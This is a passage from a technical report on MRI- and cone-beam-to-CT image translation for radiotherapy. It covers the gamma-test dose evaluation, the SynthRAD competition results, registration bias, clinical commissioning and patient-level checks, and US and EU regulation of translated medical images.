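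Unpaired training for synthetic CT began in 2017 with Wolterink and colleagues, who wanted to avoid the errors caused by misaligned pairs of MRI and CT scans. *Generative adversarial networks and adversarial methods in biomedical image analysis* (2018) explains that misalignment matches similar MRI patches to different CT values in the training data, so the network predicts a blurred compromise. Most developers have since chosen to keep paired training and align the scans better.

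### The gamma test

The standard comparison of two doses is the gamma test, which allows for both a small difference in dose and a small shift in position. For each point $r$ in the dose calculated on the synthetic CT, the software searches the dose on the real CT for the best match:

$$\gamma(r) = \min_{r_{\text{CT}}} \sqrt{\frac{|r - r_{\text{CT}}|^2}{\Delta d^2} + \frac{|D_{\text{sCT}}(r) - D_{\text{CT}}(r_{\text{CT}})|^2}{\Delta D^2}}$$

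A point passes if $\gamma$ is at most 1. With the common 2%/2 mm criterion, $\Delta D$ is 2% and $\Delta d$ is 2 mm. Suppose the dose at a point on the synthetic CT is 3% too high. If the dose on the real CT is uniform around that point, $\gamma$ is 1.5 and the point fails. If the dose 1 mm away on the real CT differs by only 1%, $\gamma$ is at most $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.71$ and the point passes.

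The gamma pass rate is the share of points that pass, usually among those that receive at least 10% of the prescribed dose. It doesn't show where the failures are. If 98% of a 1,000 cm³ region passes, the 20 cm³ that fails could be scattered along the skin or be an entire tumour 3.4 cm across. Researchers therefore also compare dose-volume histograms (DVHs), which show how much of the tumour or of a healthy organ receives at least a given dose.

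### SynthRAD2023 and SynthRAD2025

The two largest tests of synthetic CT are the competitions SynthRAD2023 and SynthRAD2025. SynthRAD2023 used brain and pelvic scans from 1,080 patients at three Dutch centres, and its organizers described it in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2024). SynthRAD2025, which they described in a 2026 report of the same name, used 2,362 pairs of head and neck, chest or abdominal scans that Thummerer and colleagues gathered from five centres. Each pair has a CT and either an MRI (890 pairs) or a cone-beam CT (1,472 pairs).

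For SynthRAD2025, the organizers prepared photon and proton plans on each test patient's real CT, then recalculated the dose of the same plans on the synthetic CT. They also tested a baseline that filled the whole body with water. The table shows the MRI-to-CT results, with the MAE measured against the real CT.

| Entry (rank of 12) | MAE (HU) | Photon pass rate (%) | Proton pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
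| KoalAI (1) | 64.8 | 98.3 | 84.0 |
| ImagePasNet (2) | 65.5 | 98.5 | 84.6 |
| BreizhCT (3) | 67.2 | 98.9 | 82.2 |
| MixCT (4) | 67.9 | 98.2 | 81.9 |
| imi-graz (12) | 145.8 | 82.5 | 55.2 |
| Body filled with water | 309.3 | 78.1 | 59.6 |

Starting from cone-beam CT was easier, with the best entry reaching an MAE of 48.3 HU and pass rates of 99.3% for photons and 88.6% for protons.

The water baseline helps show how demanding each test is. In the SynthRAD2023 MRI task, a body filled with water passed 96.7% of photon points, so a 97% photon pass rate on brain and pelvic scans is weak evidence that a network works well. The photon test in SynthRAD2025 was harder, since the same baseline passed only 78.1%. Harder regions probably also explain much of the fall in the best proton pass rate, from 97.5% in 2023 to 84.6% in 2025.

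Most of the remaining errors were around bone and at the borders between air and tissue, and they affected the dose along the whole beam path. The organizers suggest that protons did worse partly because the test's proton plans had no built-in tolerance for small errors and the real and synthetic scans may not have lined up exactly.

In their 2024 report, the SynthRAD2023 organizers proposed that a synthetic CT is clinically acceptable if its average pass rate exceeds 99% for photons and 97.5% for protons. One of the 18 MRI-to-CT teams in SynthRAD2023 met both thresholds, and none of the 12 in SynthRAD2025 met either.

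### Do better images give better doses?

In SynthRAD2025, pixel error was only moderately correlated with the dose pass rate for MRI-to-CT, with rank correlations of −0.50 for photons and −0.52 for protons. A rank correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that a lower pixel error always goes with a higher pass rate. The correlation was much stronger for cone-beam CT, at −0.81 for photons and −0.71 for protons. The dose-volume histogram (DVH) measures had almost no correlation with any other score in either task.

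In the SynthRAD2023 report, pixel error correlated weakly with pass rate (−0.37 for photons and −0.38 for protons). The SynthRAD2025 organizers describe that link as negligible, but at least for MRI, the two competitions differ less than this wording suggests.

The image score can't replace the dose test, as individual entries show. In the 2023 cone-beam task, the winner had an MAE of 50 HU and the sixth-placed team 61 HU, but their photon pass rates were 99.5% and 99.6%. In 2025, the last-placed MRI entry had less than half the pixel error of the water baseline but a lower proton pass rate. An error of 100 HU spread over fat hardly affects the dose if it averages out along the beam, while a small pocket of false bone in front of the tumour can change the dose a lot.

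### How unpaired training ranked

All 25 entries in the final analysis of SynthRAD2025 used paired training. Only one of the 32 ranked entries in SynthRAD2023, RRRocket Lollies, used unpaired training, and it came 12th of 14 in the cone-beam task.

| Cone-beam CT to CT, 2023 | MAE (HU) | Photon pass rate (%) | Proton pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, paired | 50.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 |
| RRRocket Lollies, unpaired | 71.6 | 98.4 | 92.3 |

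One entry is not enough to show whether unpaired training is worse, because it also differed from the other entries in many other ways. The competition gave every team matched scans, so teams had little reason to train without them. Neither competition had an unpaired entry for MRI-to-CT, the task that Wolterink and colleagues introduced unpaired training for. The good results in SynthRAD2025 are therefore not evidence that unpaired networks are accurate enough.

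Dose evaluation of unpaired synthetic CT is impossible only if the test patients have no real CT, though the SynthRAD2023 organizers call it impossible without stating this condition.

### Reference scans are out of place too

Software warps or shifts a real CT to fit the patient's other scan, a step called registration, but some misalignment remains. The real CT is therefore only an approximate reference for checking the synthetic CT.

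Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects training in *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision*, using data from 1,784 SynthRAD patients from six centres. They aligned the training pairs with two registration programs, one that compares brightness patterns and one that compares anatomical features extracted by a neural network. They then trained the same kind of network on each version. Several of the researchers also belonged to BreizhCT, the third-placed team in the table above.

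The networks scored better when the test scans had been aligned with the same registration program as the training scans. Some of a network's score therefore comes from learning the program's systematic errors. If a program tends to place the edge of a bone 1 mm too far out, the network learns to draw it there, and it scores better for doing so when the reference was aligned by the same program. Random misalignments in the training scans make the network blur the edge instead.

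This bias can be larger than the gaps between the leading teams. If 2% of the voxels (3D pixels) lie along misplaced bone edges and each is wrong by 900 HU, the MAE rises by 18 HU. The four best MRI-to-CT entries in SynthRAD2025 were within 3.1 HU of each other.

Registration bias also complicates the comparison with unpaired training. A network trained without pairs can't learn the registration program's systematic errors, so it may score lower for placing a bone exactly where the MRI shows it. Boussot and colleagues don't conclude that unpaired training is better, because it has its own problems with anatomical consistency, training stability and validation. They recommend also judging synthetic CT by whether it preserves the patient's anatomy. They added a training loss that compares features from a segmentation network, which gave sharper images and better anatomical scores, but they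 caution that it doesn't remove the systematic bias.

### Commissioning a product

Commissioning is the testing that a hospital does before it first uses a product on patients. *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning*, published by Cusumano, Maspero and colleagues in April 2026, is the closest thing to a common standard. Their project, MESCAL, tested four licensed products on 16 brain and 16 pelvic patients. The products were MRI Planner from Spectronic, SyngoAI from Siemens, MR Box from Therapanacea and MRCAT from Philips.

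A plan was acceptable if its DVH measures differed by less than 2% between the real and synthetic CT and its gamma pass rate reached 95% at 2%/2 mm. This was true of 37 of the 43 pelvic plans and 30 of the 39 brain plans. Overall, 18% of the plans failed, even though the software was licensed for clinical use. The MAE also varied more between products for the brain (40 to 130 HU) than for the pelvis (30 to 70 HU).

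The 95% criterion is lenient for these regions, because the water baseline in SynthRAD2023, which also used brain and pelvic scans, averaged 96.7% for photons. The DVH criterion is stricter, since the four DVH differences for that baseline added up to 9.7%, an average of about 2.4%.

MESCAL also checked whether staff got the same patient position when they aligned the synthetic CT with a cone-beam CT as when they aligned the real CT. The positions agreed within 1 mm and 1 degree in 89% of brain cases but only 74% of pelvic cases.

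A hospital can run its own software on the MESCAL scans and compare the results with the published tolerances. According to a conference abstract on the project from ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, the mandatory limits run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the acceptable plans, and the optimal limits from the 10th to the 90th. Each site remains responsible for full validation (ESTRO, 2026). The tolerances cover photon treatment of the brain and pelvis, but not proton treatment or the chest.

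Tests of single products are similarly narrow. *Clinical validation of MR‐generated synthetic CT by MRCAT for brain tumor radiotherapy* (Yip, Li and Li, 2024) recalculated the plans of 33 patients. The MAE was 38 HU for conventional treatments and 52 HU for radiosurgery, which delivers a high dose to a small target. *Clinical implementation of a commercial synthetic computed tomography solution for radiotherapy treatment* (Emin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more gradual introduction for patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in which the product was tested first on past patients and then on new ones.

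Several institutions routinely plan prostate treatment from MRI alone on machines that combine an MRI scanner with a treatment beam, according to a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*. Others routinely use synthetic CT from cone-beam scans on the Varian Ethos system.

### Checking each patient

A product that passes commissioning can still fail on an individual patient. *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy* (Lee, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 synthetic CTs with real ones at Ohio State University. The commercial software classified tissue by combining the MRI signal with an atlas of normal anatomy, and didn't use a neural network.

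In 16 of the 25 cases (64%), the software gave wrong values where bone, air and soft tissue meet. It filled air cavities near the sinuses with bone and made parts of the skull too light. In the examples Lee and colleagues show, both errors reduced the calculated dose coverage of the tumour.

Surgery caused larger errors. In two of the five patients who had had an operation, the software drew surgical mesh as bone and the bone next to it as air. In another case, a badly placed receiver coil led the software to draw parts of the skin and skull as air. The MRI looked good enough for clinical use, so a radiologist who checked only the MRI would have missed the problem.

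Lee and colleagues recommend that a medical physicist review every synthetic CT and provide checklists for commissioning and for each patient. They advise hospitals to repeat the checks after any change to the scanner, coils, sequences or software. The manufacturer has since introduced a deep-learning version that needs one MRI sequence instead of four. It should be less sensitive to movement between sequences, but Lee and colleagues expect many of the other problems to remain.

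Reviewing every scan by hand takes time, so a group at University Hospital Zurich has developed faster checks. In *Patient-specific quality assurance strategies for synthetic computed tomography in magnetic resonance-only radiotherapy* (2023), Dal Bello, Lapaeva and colleagues used a separate neural network to generate a second synthetic CT of the abdomen. The doses calculated on the two synthetic CTs agreed within 2%, and the check took less than ten minutes. It also worked for patients with air pockets or implants. However, the two networks can make the same mistake, as can repeated runs of one network.

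*Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography* (Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello, 2025) describes an automated check put into clinical use for synthetic CTs of the brain and pelvis. It catches large errors, but detecting smaller ones requires manual input. If a synthetic CT fails the check, the patient gets a normal planning CT.

### Why a good dose doesn't make a diagnostic scan

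Another baseline from SynthRAD2023 shows that a dose calculation needs little detail. The organizers took each patient's real CT and replaced every value with one of five, representing air, fat, soft tissue, bone marrow and dense bone. Everything between −20 and 120 HU became 42 HU. In the cone-beam task, these simplified scans passed at 99.9% of photon points, more than any of the 14 teams.

A radiologist couldn't use such a scan to look for a bleed or a tumour in the brain, because healthy tissue, blood and most tumours would all have the same value. A dose check would also miss the loss of the 3 cm bleed in the first table, because erasing it changes one photon beam's dose by 0.4% and moves the proton stopping point by 0.9 mm, well within the 2%/2 mm criterion.

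MRI-only planning can tolerate such an error because doctors outline the tumour on the original MRI and use the synthetic CT mainly for dose and positioning. Someone looking for a bleed on the synthetic CT would not have that protection. The MESCAL tests measured image error, dose and positioning, so a product could pass all of them and still show a lesion incorrectly.

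## Which uses do researchers and regulators accept?

Whether a translated scan is acceptable depends on its use. A synthetic CT can be good enough for calculating a radiation dose and still hide a bleed. Researchers most readily accept translation for making images to train other programs, and they object most to doctors using translated scans for diagnosis. Regulators have licensed synthetic CT products for radiotherapy, but neither the US nor the EU has written rules specifically for image translation.

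The table orders the uses by how directly an error reaches the patient, starting with the least direct.

| Use | How an error reaches the patient | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Training images for another program | Through that program's later mistakes | Widely accepted |
| Research statistics | Through a wrong finding about a group | Common, with little proof that disease effects survive |
| Automated measurement | Through a number in the patient's record | No settled position |
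| Dose planning | Through the radiation dose | Accepted for licensed products, with checks |
| Diagnostic reading | Through the diagnosis | Researchers who studied the errors advise against it |

### Training images and wrong labels

Cohen and colleagues limited their warning to images that people interpret. They say they do not want to discourage researchers from using the same methods for data augmentation (adding artificial examples to a training set). Granstedt and colleagues also see promise in synthetic training images, which could ease the shortage of medical data and protect patients' privacy. This use is acceptable mainly because developers can test the finished program on real scans before it affects anyone.

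Cohen and colleagues did not test augmentation, however, and the changes they found would make some labels in a training set wrong. Suppose radiologists have labelled 1,000 FLAIR scans as "tumour" or "healthy", and a developer translates them into T1 to train a program that recognizes tumours on T1 scans. Each translated scan keeps its original label, so if translation erases a tumour, the program is trained on a healthy-looking brain labelled "tumour".

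The next table uses the two mismatches from the prevalence arithmetic. In the first, 50% of source scans and 10% of target scans show a tumour. In the second, 10% of source scans and 50% of target scans do. Both columns assume that translation matches the target perfectly and changes as little as possible.

| | 400 of 500 tumours erased | Tumours added to 400 of 900 healthy scans |
|---|---|---|
| Translated scans that show a tumour | 100 | 500 |
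| Share of these labelled "tumour" | 100% | 20% |
| Translated scans that show no tumour | 900 | 500 |
| Share of these labelled "tumour" | 44% | 0% |

A program that estimates probabilities learns these shares. If it can't tell the added tumours from real ones, it would give a visible tumour only a 20% chance of being real, so with a 50% cut-off it would call every patient healthy.

Even with the erased tumours, the same cut-off still separates scans that show a tumour from scans that don't. But the program would estimate a 44% chance of a tumour for healthy people, so a hospital that lowered the cut-off to 30% to avoid missing cases would flag everyone. The surviving tumours are also likely to be the larger and clearer ones, which leaves the program with few examples of small tumours.

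A hidden signal could make the problem harder to spot. If the translation network erased a tumour but left a faint pattern in its place, the program could learn to recognize that pattern. It would then score well on translated scans and fail on real T1 scans, which have no such pattern.

Augmentation is therefore acceptable only if developers test the program on real, correctly labelled scans. A hundred of them would be enough to expose a program that calls everyone healthy. If developers also use translated scans for the test, they lose this check. For example, if translation had erased 20% of the tumours in the test set, a program that found every remaining tumour would appear to miss one in five.

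Developers also have a reason to test algorithms on synthetic images. In a report on a 2025 radiology conference, Allyn quotes the FDA's Aldo Badano as saying that there will never be enough patient images to test all the promising algorithms. Badano sees synthetic data as a possible solution but cautions that its reliability depends on how it was produced.

### Research statistics and automated measurement

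In group studies, random translation errors average out. If harmonization adds random error with half the standard deviation of the natural differences between people, the study needs 25% more participants to reach the same precision. But if harmonization removes a third of the difference between patients and healthy people, the study will underestimate that difference however many people take part. Researchers therefore need evidence that harmonization preserves the effects of disease, and Yang and colleagues found that such evidence was lacking.

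Cohen and colleagues' exception covers programs that learn from translated scans, but not programs that measure a patient's own translated scan. Such a measurement concerns one person, so errors cannot average out across patients. In someone with multiple sclerosis, for example, a false lesion on a translated follow-up scan could look like new disease activity and prompt a change of treatment.

Granstedt and colleagues add that several low-risk programs can form a high-risk system when each processes the output of the one before. If three such programs each preserve 97% of lesions, and their errors are independent, only about 91% of lesions remain in the final output.

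### Three objections to diagnostic use

Researchers and regulators accept translated scans more widely for dose planning than for diagnosis because physicists can measure how an error would change the treatment, and doctors still outline the tumour on the original MRI. A radiologist who diagnoses from a translated scan has neither safeguard unless the hospital also provides the source scan.

Researchers who advise against diagnostic use give different reasons. Cohen and colleagues object because distribution matching can add or remove signs of disease in the image. They advise against diagnostic use until better methods preserve the vital information or doctors have proper tools to verify the translation.

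Moriakov and colleagues object to using CycleGAN to translate between very different domains because its loss allows more than one translation. They suspect that the network's architecture, rather than the loss, usually prevents wrong translations. They expect a newer design, which makes the translation preserve a summary of the image's style, to reduce the ambiguity, but developers might still have to build in the features that matter for the task. Their objection does not rule out translation between similar scanners.

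Granstedt and colleagues object to uses such as PET-to-CT translation, where the source scan lacks the needed information. They also expect hallucinations when a patient has a disease that was absent from the training data, even if the domains are similar or the training is paired.

A developer can't answer all three objections with one remedy. Balancing the two collections addresses only Cohen and colleagues' concern, and even matched pairs don't solve the problem of missing information.

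### The case for accepting more

Developers argue that going without a scan also harms patients. A missing MRI sequence can prevent a tumour-outlining program from working, and a second scan can mean more radiation or a longer wait. Unpaired training can also work well, as when Wolterink and colleagues' unpaired network made a smaller error against the real CT than their paired one did. Granstedt and colleagues themselves write that AI in medical devices does not have to be perfect to be useful, especially if it improves on existing care.

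The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that an overly strict or overly lax framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

The case for using synthetic scans is strongest when software needs an image in a particular format. Planning software needs Hounsfield values to calculate a radiation dose, and an outlining program may not run without a FLAIR image. A synthetic scan can meet both needs. The case is much weaker for diagnosis, because a synthetic scan can't replace the information that a real PET scan would have added.

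Counting errors is also not enough to show that a network improves on existing care. Granstedt and colleagues point out that an AI model can make fewer harmful errors and still lead to worse outcomes, because plausible errors get past the people who usually catch them. Suppose conventional images contain ten serious errors per 1,000 scans and radiologists catch eight, while AI images contain five and radiologists catch one. Two errors then reach patients from the conventional images and four from the AI images.

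### What US rules require

Most imaging devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Delfino and colleagues, who give their own views and not FDA policy, write that the FDA reviews each device for a stated use and that the manufacturer's data must support that use.

Many imaging devices have a very general stated use, such as producing diagnostic images of the whole body. Manufacturers typically support this claim with laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality, which can miss an erased lesion. Delfino and colleagues therefore warn that doctors can't assume such a device has been tested for every clinical task. A manufacturer can choose to claim a specific task, but then has to provide data for it.

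The FDA's guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the main expectations: explaining how the model works, testing it on representative populations, addressing bias, and monitoring its performance after release. For a translation product, a representative test would have to include patients with lesions.

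This document is still a draft, marked "not for implementation". On 1 October 2026 the FDA named finalizing it as one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It had been a second-tier item on the previous year's list.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance. Some changes to a device require a new submission, which a manufacturer can avoid by having the FDA approve a plan in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass, and the likely effects. Allyn reports that the FDA had authorized more than 110 devices with such plans by late 2025.

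These plans matter for translation because retraining can change which lesions the network preserves. Suppose 20% of both source and target scans show a tumour, and the manufacturer then adds healthy target scans until only 10% of the target scans show one. A network that matched the new target collection perfectly would erase at least half of the tumours in the source scans. It could still pass if the plan tested only PSNR and SSIM. A useful plan would set limits on erased and added lesions and report the share of diseased scans in each new training set.

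Neither guidance document is binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) overstates the documents' legal force when it describes managing hallucinations throughout a product's life as a regulatory obligation under them. The underlying duties, including premarket review and harm reporting, are binding.

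### Is a translation network generative AI?

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025. The FDA's paper for the first meeting, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content, including images. CycleGAN fits this definition, but the paper deals mainly with large models that can perform many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. It describes hallucinations that look authentic to users as a significant challenge where accuracy is critical.

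In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the FDA proposes rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

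A translated scan is hard to place in this scheme. It ranks low on the activity scale because it only provides information, but a missed tumour can have the gravest consequences. The activity scale may also understate the risk, because doctors can disregard a program's advice but tend to treat a scan as evidence.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would suit image translation poorly, because a doctor who never sees an erased lesion can't report it. The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the agency has been reluctant to do this, although existing guidance allows it in some cases.

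The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Drafting guidance on generative AI is another of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, but Covington warns that a formal policy could take months or years.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, covers software with a medical purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organization called a notified body has to assess it before sale. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that translates scans for tumour diagnosis could therefore be in class III.

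A hospital that builds its own network can use it on its own patients without review by a notified body. To do so, the hospital must meet the regulation's safety requirements, document why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and not transfer the network to another organization. A hospital could therefore use a CycleGAN that no outside body has examined.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Developers must use training data that are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This affects augmentation, because a scan labelled "tumour" is an error in the data if translation has removed the tumour. The Act also requires human oversight. It exempts AI built solely for scientific research, an exemption that would cover many harmonization tools.

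Under the Act, these requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the requirements apply directly.

### Labels, source scans, populations and monitoring

Researchers and regulators have proposed four main safeguards for translated images, and their legal force differs.

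| Safeguard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling synthetic images | Recommended by researchers | Machine-readable mark required by the AI Act, with exceptions |
| Keeping the source scan beside the translation | Good practice | Good practice |
| Stating the populations covered | Stated use required; tests on representative populations recommended | Patient groups and limitations required in the instructions |
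| Monitoring after release | Reports of harm required; monitoring for falling performance mostly recommended | Monitoring plan required |

Delfino and colleagues consider it essential for readers to know when AI has reconstructed or enhanced an image. Granstedt and colleagues warn that AI output could make medical databases unsuitable for training later programs. Developers can remove translated scans from an archive only if the scans are labeled.

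The AI Act's marking rule, scheduled for August 2026, requires a mark that software can detect, not an on-screen label, so a radiologist may never see it. The rule also exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. A manufacturer could argue that this exemption covers harmonizing images from two scanners, but the argument would be hard to make for turning an MRI into a CT.

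Showing the source scan beside the translation helps a radiologist check only what appears in both. It doesn't help them check new detail in the translation, which is what a doctor would most want from it. Reading the source scan also takes time, which reduces any time the translation saves.

A useful description of the population would list the diseases in each of the two training collections and how common they were, as well as age, sex and body part. Neither the EU requirement to name patient groups nor the US requirement to state the intended use clearly covers that comparison of diseases.

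US manufacturers must monitor reports of harm, report corrections and recall faulty products. The FDA can also order studies after release for some class II and class III devices, such as those whose failure would be likely to cause serious harm. EU manufacturers must collect and review data on their devices throughout their lifetime. But neither system will find many erased lesions if it relies on complaints.

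A hospital can look for lesions erased by the network by also giving a small random sample of patients the real target scan. Suppose 100 patients a year have both scans, 30 of them have one lesion each, and the network erases 5% of lesions. The hospital then has a 79% chance of finding at least one erased lesion within a year.
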